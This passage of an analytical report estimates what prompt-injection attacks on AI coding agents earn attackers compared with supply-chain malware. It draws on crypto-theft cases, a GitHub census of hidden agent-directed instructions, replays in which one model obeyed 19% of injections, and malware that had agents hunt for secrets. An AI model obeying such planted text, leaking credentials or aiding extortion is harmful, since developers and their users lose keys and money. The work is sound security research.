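| chalk and debug, 2025 | Publishing rights to at least 18 packages | Redirecting payments in browsers | About two hours | Under $50 at first count, about $600 later | Probably nearly all |
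| Trust Wallet, 2025 | A key for publishing a browser extension | Copying recovery phrases | A month from the worm to the theft, then about two days | About $8.5 million | Unclear, but about half reached exchanges and swap services within days |
| Bybit, 2025 | A supplier's cloud account, through one developer | Misleading the staff who approved a transfer | Two to three weeks from break-in to theft | About $1.5 billion | About 96% after two months, before laundering costs |
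| Binance, 2026 | Engineers' computers and a token for deploying software | Sending money out of hot wallets | Five months of preparation, then about 20 minutes for most of the money | About $6.4 billion | At most $2.6 billion by late November, before further laundering costs |

### What other stolen access sells for

Most software teams don't control a cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who breaks into one has to sell the access, extort the company, or use the company's resources, and all three usually pay far less than the thefts above. Criminals' prices are poorly documented. The prices below come from security companies, mostly between 2021 and 2025, and asking prices may exceed what buyers pay.

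The easiest thing to sell is a "log", the bundle of passwords and session tokens that malware collects from one computer. Logs have typically sold for about $10 each on Russian Market, a large criminal shop, and sometimes for as little as $2. Herley's sources reported far lower prices, 10 to 18 cents, for control of an infected machine. Logs are still cheap, partly because the buyer has to search them for anything useful. A developer's log with a working cloud key would be worth much more to someone who knew the key was there, so an attacker can earn more by sorting the logs before selling them.

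Access to a company's network sells for more. The security company Rapid7 reported in 2025 that brokers asked an average of about $2,700. An earlier study by KELA, a company that monitors criminal markets, found an average of $5,400 but a median of $1,000, because a few expensive listings raised the average. The invented campaign's payoff of $2,000 is therefore about right for an attacker who breaks into ordinary companies and sells the access. The buyer takes on most of the later profit and risk.

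The buyer is often an extortionist. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, reported that 23% of victims in the cases it handled paid in the third quarter of 2025. The average payment was about $377,000 and the median was $140,000. Multiplying the average by the share that paid gives about $87,000 per case. When attackers stole data without locking the victim's computers, 19% paid. An attacker who reaches a single developer's machine will probably only steal data, since locking a whole company's systems takes wider access and more work. Extortionists also share their takings with the people who supply the ransomware and the access.

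Stolen computing time costs victims far more than it earns thieves. In 2022 the security company Sysdig estimated that a group called TeamTNT had made about $8,100 by mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts, while the victims' bills came to about $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group earned. Keys for AI services may be easier to profit from, since a thief can resell access to a powerful model. Sysdig calculated in 2024 that thieves with one victim's credentials could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges. The thieves' income would be much lower, because their customers expect a large discount and victims cancel the key once they see the bill.

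Source code is often a company's most expensive asset to produce, but it is hard to sell because honest competitors won't buy it and few criminals could build a business on it. In 2021, hackers who had stolen source code from the video-game company Electronic Arts reportedly asked $28 million for it. They found no buyer, failed to extort the company, and released the files for free. A spy agency, however, can search stolen code for flaws to exploit later. The network-equipment company F5 disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed attackers had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed, but nobody has credibly estimated what that material was worth to them.

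The conversion rate an attacker needs to break even varies widely across these prices. In the invented campaign, 100 agents obey and the fixed cost is $5,000, so the attacker must earn an average of $50 per obeyed instruction. Selling all 100 logs at $10 each would bring in only $1,000. Two sales of network access at $2,700 each would cover the cost, so q must be about 2%. With average extortion payments, the attacker would break even if one obeyed instruction in 7,500 led to a payment, or about one payment in 75 such campaigns. With thefts the size of Trust Wallet's, one obeyed instruction in 170,000 would have to lead to a theft, or one theft in 1,700 campaigns.

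The calculation overstates the attacker's profit because it leaves out the weeks of negotiation that extortion takes and the reputation that a seller needs on a criminal forum. It also assumes that every instruction an agent follows is equally likely to reach a wallet, although most have no chance and the few with a good chance are at companies that hold other people's cryptocurrency.

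## Which organizations attackers choose

Attackers choose targets under uncertainty. The few companies that hold other people's cryptocurrency are easy to identify, but an outsider can't easily tell which of their engineers keeps a useful key on a laptop, which coding agent that engineer runs, or how fast the security staff would react. In the profit equation, the attacker has to guess an organization's reach (N), obedience rate (p), conversion rate (q) and payoff (V). V is usually the easiest to guess, because many wallets' balances are public. The other three depend mostly on private matters such as permissions, sandboxes and working habits.

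### The cost of false leads

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls a target viable if attacking it yields a profit. Wealth alone doesn't make a target viable, because the thief also has to get the money out. Let d be the share of targets that are viable, G the net gain from attacking a viable one, and C the cost of attacking one that yields nothing. Attacking everyone is profitable on average if

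d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

With planted text, C is mainly the labor of checking each haul of stolen data. In the invented campaign, checking a haul costs $50 and a valuable haul is worth $2,000, so G is $1,950. Checking all 100 hauls is therefore worthwhile if more than 2.5% are valuable, and 5% are. If only 1% were, the attacker would spend $5,000 to find one haul worth $2,000.

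An attacker who can't afford to pursue every lead has to pick the promising ones, and this gets harder as viable targets become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a worthless one 90% of the time when shown one of each. The most profitable strategy is to attack about 82% of the viable targets when one target in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in 100 is. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Most viable targets escape in the second case because reaching them would mean paying for too many failed attacks.

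Attackers learn to recognize good targets mainly from their past victims, which gives groups with a long record an advantage over newcomers. The people behind the 100 cryptocurrency thefts that TRM Labs attributes to North Korea, for example, presumably know better than any newcomer which employees tend to have access to wallets.

Attackers can also avoid false leads by getting victims to select themselves, which is Herley's answer to the question in the paper's title. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune and another 34% named other West African countries, even though naming them puts most readers on their guard. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes labor. An absurd story puts off people who would have backed out later anyway. A more believable story would probably attract more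 replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but still earn less.

Herley didn't compare what different emails earned, so this explanation is plausible but untested. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post responding to the paper, objects that many victims are not gullible, and that the scam exploits a particular bias in people who are otherwise careful about risk. If so, the email selects for a different trait than Herley supposed, but it still saves the scammer labor as long as people who reply are more likely to pay than people who don't.

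### PromptMink

Attackers can target people who have something to steal by publishing software packages that are useful only to them. The PromptMink campaign worked this way. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that also lures developers with fake job interviews. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

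The bait packages offered functions for launching and trading cryptocurrency tokens, many of them on the Solana blockchain. Few people would install one unless their project handled a wallet. If bait like this raised the share of valuable hauls in the invented campaign from 1% to 10%, checking 100 hauls would earn $15,000 after labor costs instead of losing $3,000.

The bait packages delivered malicious code through their dependencies and contained none themselves. Each listed many dependencies, most of them popular and harmless, along with a few malicious ones that posed as ordinary utilities. On 7 October 2025, npm removed the main malicious package. The attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then updated the bait to install it. On 20 November, when the security company JFrog published a report on part of the campaign, the attackers switched another bait package to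 the renamed package.

This arrangement protects the bait package, which gains downloads and a reputation slowly. The malicious package behind it is easy to replace, so a takedown that removes only that package interrupts the thefts for a while but leaves the bait package and its users in place.

The attackers also stole more over time. Their early code collected configuration files, where developers often keep keys. Later versions gave them lasting access to the victim's machine, and by March 2026 the attackers were copying entire projects. A victim with no wallet might now provide source code or a way into an employer's systems, so more of the people they tricked were worth attacking.

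Nobody has published what the campaign cost. One worker paid $100,000 a year would have cost about $58,000 over seven months. The attackers could recover that with 30 break-ins that each brought in $2,000, or from a single wallet holding that much. Chatty comments in the code suggest that they also had AI write much of it.

### Were agents easier to fool than people?

Pezo writes that Famous Chollima's packages have tricked coding agents more successfully than people, but gives no measurements and names only two users of the packages. In January 2026, a bot called Zora reported on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token. It later mentioned that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit (a saved change to a project) co-authored by Claude Opus added the same bait to openpaw-graveyard, an automated trading agent apparently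 built for a programming contest. The bait brought in the malicious package, which exposed the keys of anyone who ran the project. Pezo does not say how much, if anything, was stolen in either case.

Both known uses of the package involved agents, but Pezo found them through traces that people installing it by hand wouldn't leave. One was on Moltbook, which is for agents, and the other was a commit that names Claude, because coding agents often add themselves as co-authors. A fair comparison would need the share of agents and the share of people who installed the package after considering it, but npm's download counts don't separate the two groups. The commit also doesn't show whether Claude chose the package or the developer asked for it by name.

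Pezo's other evidence is the documentation, which praised each package so heavily that the attackers may have written it for agents. However, they used a language model to write at least some of it. One README still contained a question the model had generated about whether to disguise that file as well. Language models tend to write tidy, enthusiastic documentation for any audience, and people like it too.

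ReversingLabs sells tools that warn agents about bad packages, so it benefits if people believe the claim, though the claim may still be true. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving agents and developers the same tasks, placing a harmless copy of the bait package among the search results, and counting how many in each group install it.

The commit shows that a coding agent helped add a North Korean bait package to a real project. But it is not evidence about the obedience rate, p, because the bait relied on an attractive description and Pezo describes no planted instructions in it.

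### Breaking in widely and choosing afterwards

Some attackers compromise as many machines as they can and decide later which ones deserve more work. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (Amazon Web Services, 29 July 2026, amended 11 August) attributes attacks on four npm packages to a single group. The attackers altered typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026. Amazon has medium confidence in the attribution, which it bases on reused code, similar methods and traces of the attackers' servers. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google (2026) also attribute the axios attack to a financially motivated North Korean group.

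Few people downloaded the altered typo-crypto, and Amazon thinks the group was rehearsing. The later attacks reached far more machines. The security company Wiz estimated that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Amazon concludes that compromising a few popular packages is "far more efficient" for such a group than attacking organizations one at a time.

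Compromising a popular package is an efficient way to gain access, but that access may earn little. The debug and chalk attack, which only redirected payments in browsers, earned about $600, while the attackers who singled out Bybit and Binance took billions. The code in axios installed a back door on developers' computers, which allows an attacker to look around and pick the most profitable victims. If one group carried out both package attacks, it may have learned from the earlier one. But that attribution was made with medium confidence and could be wrong, and $600 is an odd result for a government-backed group.

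AI now does some of the work of sorting through thousands of compromised machines, which people used to do themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, then analyzed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. That November, Anthropic described a Chinese espionage campaign in which people chose about 30 targets themselves and used Claude Code for most of the breaking in. The two campaigns probably chose targets differently because spies usually want information from a particular organization, while extortionists can take money from any victim. Neither attack used text planted for a victim's agent to read.

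Cheaper sorting makes poorer victims worth pursuing. If checking a haul costs $1 instead of $50, the share of hauls that must be valuable to cover that cost falls from 2.5% to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Many ordinary companies have probably escaped attention because they weren't worth an hour of a criminal's time, and cheaper sorting removes some of that protection.

### Coinbase

On 3 September 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that AI generated about 40% of the company's daily code and set a goal of more than 50% by October. In the same week, HiddenLayer published its CopyPasta demonstration against Cursor, the tool most Coinbase engineers preferred. cryptonewz's *Coinbase’s Go-To AI Coding Tool Found Vulnerable to ‘CopyPasta’ Exploit* (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk article, presented Coinbase as at risk but reported no attack on the company.

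Coinbase had been a target months earlier. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* traces a large attack in March 2025 back to an attempt on agentkit, a Coinbase open-source project that the attackers probably meant to use for further break-ins. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers failed to reach Coinbase's secrets or publish any of its packages. They then spent several days preparing a wider attack through tj-actions/changed-files, an automation tool that more than 23,000 repositories used. Agentkit helps developers give AI agents cryptocurrency wallets, but the attackers targeted the project's public build process, not a coding agent.

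Coinbase already limited where AI could write code by the time of the CopyPasta coverage. *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, an August 2025 company post by Cesmat and Venkatramani, describes a "repository sensitivity matrix", criteria that a repository's owners must meet before anyone uses AI tools on its code. AI use was growing fastest in user interfaces and less sensitive systems, and the engineers working on the exchange's critical systems had gained less from it.

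Agents now do much more of the work. *Coding Had a Concurrency Problem* (Rodi and Wolf, 2026) describes Coinbase engineers who each run three or four agents at once. Users of one internal tool merged 5,068 pull requests in one month, with the company's repository controls still in place. Arize's *How Coinbase Wallet built an agent-first product development lifecycle*, a summary of a 2026 talk by the wallet app's head of product engineering, says that people still test and approve any change that affects the movement of money, while panels of agents can review lower-risk changes. It also says that security reviews that once took three days can take five minutes. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment* reports that Coinbase said in late November 2026 that dedicated agents review every line of code before it goes into use.

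These descriptions come from Coinbase or from Arize, which sells tools for monitoring agents, and they mostly concern the quality of finished code, not the keys an agent could leak while writing it. Binance's attackers reached the machines of wallet engineers through a colleague's computer, so the laptop of an engineer who works on a low-risk repository can still give attackers a route to more sensitive systems. Armstrong has said that companies should assume malware may reach their employees. That assumption is a sounder starting point than line-by-line review, though Coinbase's public descriptions don't show how much access an engineer's machine has.

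### Does announcing agent use attract attackers?

The March 2025 attempt came before the August post and Armstrong's remarks, so neither can have caused it. Coinbase held customers' money and maintained public code that an attacker could use to get in. Bybit and Binance also held enough assets to attract attackers, whatever tools their programmers used.

A company that announces it uses coding agents also tells attackers little that they don't already assume. If 90% of software companies use coding agents, confirming that a particular company does raises an attacker's expected return from planted text by only about 11%. Choosing a company where a break-in would yield $10 million instead of $2,000 raises the return 5,000-fold, if everything else is equal.

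More detailed announcements could matter more. A company that says its agents approve and merge their own changes reveals that fewer people will review a bad change. Naming the agent tells attackers which one to test their attacks on, although the marks that agents leave on public commits often show this already. An attacker who guesses the wrong agent may lose little, since text tuned on one model can work on others.

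Data on attempted attacks would help settle whether announcing the use of agents adds to a company's risk. Researchers would need to compare companies that publicized their agents with companies that had similar assets but didn't, counting attempts before and after the publicity. If publicity attracts attackers, attempts should rise mainly at the companies that sought it, and the increase should come from methods that need an agent, such as rule files written for the tool the company named. If attackers choose by assets, companies that hold more money should face more attempts, and fake interviews and malicious packages should remain as common as before.

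A small effect would be hard to detect. Binance stopped 57 other attacks in 2026, or five or six a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise, researchers would need about 430 attempts at the comparison companies alone, assuming the attempts are independent. One exchange of Binance's size would take more than six years to record that many. Ten could do it in about eight months, but companies seldom publish the attacks they stop, so someone would first have to persuade competitors to share their records.

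Decoys would give a quicker answer. Researchers could set up pairs of fake companies that appear to have the same assets, advertise that one company in each pair uses AI agents, and see which attracts more attacks. This would show how automated and careless attackers choose targets, but a patient group that spends months researching a company's staff would probably notice that a decoy has no employees.

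### Five kinds of victim

The ratings in this table are rough judgments from the cases in this and earlier sections.

| Victim | What a break-in can yield | Main obstacle | Attackers most likely to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Millions to billions of dollars | Security staff, approval rules and frozen funds | State groups |
| Small cryptocurrency project | Usually a modest wallet, occasionally a large one | Finding the projects with money | State groups and ordinary criminals |
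| Open-source maintainer | The right to publish code that millions install | Removal within hours | Groups that can exploit many victims quickly |
| Software supplier | Access to its customers | Learning how the customers use the product | State groups, including spies |
| Ordinary company | A few thousand dollars for access, more from extortion | Low value per victim | Criminals who automate their work |

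Exchanges offer the largest payoffs, but attackers need the most money to keep trying until they succeed. Herley considers an attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 on each target and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. That attacker has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Suppose an attempt on an exchange costs $20,000 and a success brings in $10 million, while an attempt on a small cryptocurrency project costs $200 and a success brings in $50,000. The attacker breaks even with one success in 500 attempts on exchanges or one in 250 on small projects, so exchanges can be profitable at a lower success rate. At those break-even rates, however, the attacker has about a 37% chance of failing in all of 500 attempts on exchanges and losing $10 million, and the same chance of failing in all of 250 attempts on small projects and losing $50,000. Only a state could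 afford to lose $10 million this way, and it would probably run out of large exchanges before making 500 attempts.

Small projects have fewer defenses. A single developer may write the code, run the agent and hold the wallet key on one computer, with no security team to notice a theft and little hope of getting an issuer to freeze the money within minutes. PromptMink suggests that state groups, as well as petty criminals, attack these projects.

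Maintainers rarely have much money, but a maintainer's publishing token gives an attacker access to everyone who installs that maintainer's packages, if only for a few hours. Maintainers are also unusually easy to reach with planted text, because open-source projects invite strangers to submit bug reports and code. An attacker can send text to a chosen maintainer's agent for free, whereas the public can't comment on an exchange's private repositories. Companies that publish open-source code, as Coinbase did with agentkit, are exposed in the same way.

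Attackers often target a supplier to reach one of its customers, as the thieves who reached Bybit through Safe{Wallet} did. A supplier can therefore be a target because a customer is wealthy, even if its own accounts hold almost nothing.

Few attackers would single out an ordinary company, but it may fall victim to an attack on everyone with a similar setup. Variety in companies' weaknesses helps protect them from such attacks. In one of Herley's examples, a profit-seeking attacker pursues 34% of viable victims when the whole population is open to the same attack, but only about 2% when its weaknesses are divided evenly among 20 different attacks. Coding agents reduce that variety because many companies run the same few models with the same default settings and the same names for their rule files.

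## Why recorded attacks of this kind are rare

The available counts suggest that attackers rarely plant text for coding agents, even though such text is easy to write and many companies run the same few agents with the same settings. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, and the READMEs of the site's two million most-starred repositories, and found 47 attacks.

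### The GitHub census

The researchers looked for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display. They had also searched a month of data for phrases typical of such attacks, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, mostly coincidences of wording or people discussing attacks.

About 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141 candidates. Of those, 7,890 consisted entirely of text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own forms. The researchers read the other 5,251 one by one and kept 2,281.

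| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 4 |

Most of this text is friendly. For example, an agent notes that it has claimed a task so that another doesn't start the same work, or a team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese. Attacks make up 2% of the 2,281 findings, or about one in 3.3 million of the items searched.

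Of those 43 attacks, 24 (56%) were aimed at an agent run by the project, usually one that sorts new bug reports. Nineteen of the 43 (44%) targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nineteen tried to steal credentials, 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task, and eight tried to falsify its decisions, for instance by getting it to pass a report it should have stopped. Nine named the agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's configuration first.

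One account wrote 11 of the 43 attacks. It posted the same request in each of its own repositories, asking any agent that worked on them to star them all and follow the account. Without those 11, the share of attacks aimed at the six companies and the share seeking credentials each rise to 59%, and the share addressing a project's own agent rises to 75%.

The four README attacks used only two texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One text told visitors' agents to buy a particular token, and the other told them to run a long setup without asking the user. In case attackers preferred obscure new projects, Nakibly and Babo also checked 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks.

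Some of the 43 were probably security research. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several of the targeted projects offer bounties for reported flaws. The authors' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, whereas a thief would probably use a throwaway account. Thieves may therefore have made far fewer than 47 attempts. Both researchers work for Radware, a security company that had no commercial reason to understate the threat.

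Attacks also show no clear growth. The census covers every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, and the monthly counts of attacks were 15, 5, 8 and 4. The June count includes all 11 repeated requests. Without those, the rate is about one attack in 4.5 million items, compared with about one in 4.3 million in a partial archive that mostly covers the previous nine months. From June to September, the rate at which projects used hidden text to coordinate their own agents grew fivefold.

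### What the census missed

The census covers only text hidden from people in a few public places on GitHub. It leaves out visible persuasion, such as a flattering package description or a misleading bug report. It also leaves out the contents of packages, license files, rule files, skill marketplaces and private repositories. Its coverage of comments is thin because the archive that supplied them held only about 2% of GitHub's issues by August 2026. The screening models may also have missed some attacks, since they misclassified 11 of the 43 and the errors were caught only when a person read them.

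These gaps are serious because the two clearest real cases of planted instructions fall inside them. The cloned Paperclip skills were on a marketplace, and the rule file that Forever Security found was in a customer's Downloads folder. The census is good evidence that few people hide attacks in GitHub's public discussions, but it provides little evidence of how many attackers put them elsewhere.

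Serious attacks also appear to be rare on the public web. In April 2026 Google described a search for instructions aimed at AI systems in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments by the websites' owners. Google found few advanced attacks, and none that copied methods researchers had published in 2025.

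Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rate that would roughly triple them in a year. But Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33. Google also began by searching for well-known phrases, the approach that mostly produced false alarms on GitHub. Such a search misses attackers who use unfamiliar wording, which may partly explain why the attacks looked crude.

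Google expects more and better attacks because it thinks their costs and benefits are shifting. Compromised AI systems used to be unreliable at carrying out harmful actions, but current ones are capable enough to be worth attacking, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work. Those changes would raise the conversion rate (q) and the payoff (V) in the profit equation and lower the fixed cost (F). The reasoning is sound, but the count on GitHub, which runs seven months later than Google's data, is flat and doesn't yet show the effect.

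Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both Google's results and a search by the security company Forcepoint. Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organized tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### Agents that refuse

Attackers may make few attempts because agents seldom obey them. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, giving each model the role of the agent under attack and tools that recorded its actions without carrying them out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight, or 19%. It obeyed four of the eight attempts to forge a decision but only four of the 19 attempts to steal credentials. When the researchers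 removed the HTML comments, no model obeyed any of the attacks.

A model that obeyed 7% of the time would have about a 4% chance of resisting all 43 attacks. The four clean results are therefore consistent with the low but nonzero rates that laboratories measure for frontier agents. The replay also recorded only each model's first response and approximated the projects' real settings.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reported similar results for web pages. It found about 15,400 planted instructions, most of them in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, and tested 100 of them on 13 models asked to summarize the pages. Small models followed the instructions 8% of the time when given the page as plain text, and less often in other formats. Proprietary models followed them 0.6% of the time overall.

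Refusals reduce an attacker's profit most when few sessions read the text. Suppose someone spends an hour, worth $50, writing a bug report for one project's agent. One session reads it, and 5% of obeyed instructions lead to something the attacker can sell. If the agent obeys 19% of the time, a success must be worth about $5,300 for the attacker to break even. At 1%, it must be worth $100,000. Few repositories could yield that much, but control of a major company's developer tools might. This fits the attackers' preference for such projects, as does the hope of a bounty or publicity.

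However, agents that sort bug reports run on every new report, so projects have a reason to choose small, cheap models like Luna for them. Attackers can also rent the models to test their texts and discard those that fail. Most of the recorded texts seem too weak to have passed such a test, unless they worked on older models. If refusals were the main deterrent, attacks should also have been more common in 2025, when some agents obeyed more than 80% of the time in tests. They don't appear to have been, though the archive contains only 11 attacks and fewer projects ran agents then.

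### Access that is hard to sell

Many of the recorded attackers wanted things worth little or nothing. The person who sent the 11 repeated requests wanted stars. Another person knew that the owner of a chat-based game had a coding agent build players' suggestions, so they asked for a new command and hid an award of a million game points in the request.

Credentials from a project's automation can also be hard to sell. The access token that GitHub gives an automated job normally expires when the job ends, so a thief has to use it almost immediately and can't sell it. Two of the attempts Forcepoint found didn't require selling anything, because they were meant to steer agents into sending money through PayPal or Stripe.

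But ordinary malware is common, even though thieves who use it face the same difficulty. People who steal passwords can sell them for a few dollars without knowing how to empty a wallet, and North Korea's groups, which do know how, have plenty of experience with malicious packages. A shortage of people who can turn access into money helps explain why most break-ins earn little, but not why attackers plant code so much more often than instructions.

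### Attacks that nobody notices

A theft through planted text may leave little evidence. The victim sees that someone has used a stolen key but may never learn that an agent leaked it, especially if nobody kept a record of what the agent had read. Forever Security noticed the rule file on its customer's machine only because the agent tried to install a package that was already on a list of known malware.

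Projects also rarely remove attacks. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Eight had been deleted, seven by the account that had asked for stars and one by a targeted project. Maintainers had closed some of the bug reports, but agents can still read the text of a closed report. So few removals by projects suggest that maintainers rarely notice hidden text, although some may have seen it and judged it harmless.

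The census counts attempts, though, whether or not they succeeded, so unnoticed successes can't explain why the researchers found so few in the places they searched. Unnoticed attacks could be common elsewhere, but even a very large undercount would leave planted instructions much rarer than malicious code. If the census missed 99 attacks for every one it found, the true number would be 4,700, whereas a single campaign in 2025 put more than 150,000 harmful packages on public registries.

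Very large thefts are also hard to overlook. Investigators traced the $1.5 billion Bybit theft to one developer's computer at a supplier, and an exchange that lost a similar sum through planted text would probably investigate as thoroughly. Unnoticed attacks are more likely to be small thefts or espionage, where the victim may not know anything was taken.

### Ordinary malware reaches the same people

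The best explanation for why recorded attacks of this kind are rare is that most attackers who could plant text in a package could plant malicious code there instead. Three attacks in 2025 compromised more than 500 npm packages in total, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025). Attackers also tend to keep using a method that is still profitable. Even the PromptMink group, whose packages at least one agent helped to install, relied on malicious code.

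Nakibly and Babo found 30 conventional attacks among the hidden texts their models had flagged. These were attempts to slip commands into projects' automated workflows without involving an AI agent, and the researchers left them out of the count. The real number of such attempts is presumably much higher, because the search was designed to find text aimed at agents.

Three attacks show how criminals have reached the users of coding agents. In the first, in August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the Nx development toolkit's automation on GitHub to steal the project's npm publishing token, then used it to release malicious versions of the toolkit. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that these versions stayed up for just over five hours. They ran a script on installation that collected passwords, keys and wallet files.

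The script also checked the computer for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it asked the agent to list files that might contain secrets, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package*. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft. The attackers published the stolen data in more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*.

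In the Nx attack, malware already running on the victims' computers started AI agents and told them to search those computers. It gave them the request as if the user had typed it, and models are more likely to follow a user's request than text in a file. People sometimes cite Nx as a prompt injection attack, but the agents didn't come across a stranger's text while working on something else.

The Miasma worm of June 2026 did not rely on persuasion. In one affected project, the attackers disguised the change as a routine dependency update. It added six files, five of which only started the sixth, a program that stole credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories. Most tools ask users whether they trust a folder before running commands from its settings files, but only once, and SafeDep says developers click through without reading.

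On 29 October 2026 an attacker placed tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace that serves the Cursor editor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began with an access key exposed by Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding agents' sessions, a small number of which contained working credentials. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there, including one that gave access to the marketplace's files. The tampered copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

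Anyone who could alter that extension could presumably have changed what the agent did, but the attacker added a conventional back door instead. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, errors in the code and the lack of administrator rights on most computers usually stopped the step that would have let the attacker log in. The extension still sent the attacker details of each machine. Cursor has an interest in describing the damage as small, but it published enough technical detail for others to check its account.

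Agents played a part in all three attacks. They searched for secrets in the Nx attack, their settings files launched Miasma, and their session records and popularity helped the Cursor attacker. But none of the attacks depended on an agent following instructions in text it found while working.

### When persuading the agent pays more

The extra profit from persuading an agent is what the attacker would earn from planted text, minus what the same attacker would earn by running malicious code:

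extra profit = (N × p × q × V − F) − (N′ × e × q′ × V′ − F′)

The first bracket uses the terms of the profit equation. In the second, N′ is the number of sessions the malicious code reaches, e is the share of those sessions in which it runs, and q′, V′ and F′ are the conversion rate, payoff and fixed cost for code.

If the two methods differ only in how often they work, the extra profit from using text instead of malicious code is N × q × V × (p − e), which is positive only if agents obey the text more often than the code runs. In the hypothetical campaign, the text brings in $10,000. Malicious code that reached the same 10,000 sessions and ran in half of them would bring in $500,000. The two methods would bring in the same amount only if defenders stopped the code after it had reached 200 sessions.

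Malicious text can earn an attacker more than malicious code if it stays online much longer. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed online for 22 days after they became malicious, more than 260 times as long as researchers took to spot the same password stealer in two PyPI packages. If reach were proportional to time online, and the code ran in half of the sessions, the text would earn more if agents obeyed it more than about 0.2% of the time. Reach isn't proportional to time online, because the skills became popular and the packages probably didn't. But agents probably follow the setup instructions of a skill that their user chose far more often than that.

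Text is also the better method of attack when the target is unlikely to run an attacker's code. An agent that sorts bug reports reads what strangers write but has no reason to install their packages, so e is close to zero and any profitable text attack is better than a code attack. The GitHub census fits this well, since 17 of the 43 attacks targeted such agents. Even against these agents, attackers sometimes have a conventional alternative, as the flaw in Nx's automation showed.

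Text that manipulates an agent can have a further advantage over malicious code, because some agents can approve changes or use outside services whose keys are never stored on the developer's computer. But malicious code on that computer can often copy the agent's login token and do the same things, so the advantage is limited to access that the token alone doesn't provide.

Finally, an attacker can use both methods, as the Nx attackers did. The extra profit is the value of whatever the agents find that the code would have missed, minus the cost of adding the request. Suppose the code is already running on 5,000 computers with agents, and writing the request takes $200 of work. To break even, the request has to bring in an average of four cents per computer. If 4% of the agents obey, each of those has to find only $1 worth of extra secrets. The main risk to the attacker is that an agent refuses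 and tells its user, which could expose malware that would otherwise have kept stealing.

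## Whether attackers have a cost advantage over defenders

People who defend computer systems often say that attackers have the easier job because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attempt. Planting text for an agent to read costs almost nothing, but checking everything the agent reads is expensive. The attacker also keeps the proceeds, while the losses are spread across many people who each have little reason to pay for protection.

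The claims that attackers need only one success and can produce text cheaply are only partly right as arguments for a cost advantage, because defenders can stop an attack at any of several steps, and one check can protect millions of users. The claim about who bears the losses is stronger.

### One success, several steps

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrates the attacker's advantage with a large program that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, with a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from the assumptions, so the attacker's advantage is larger than he calculated.

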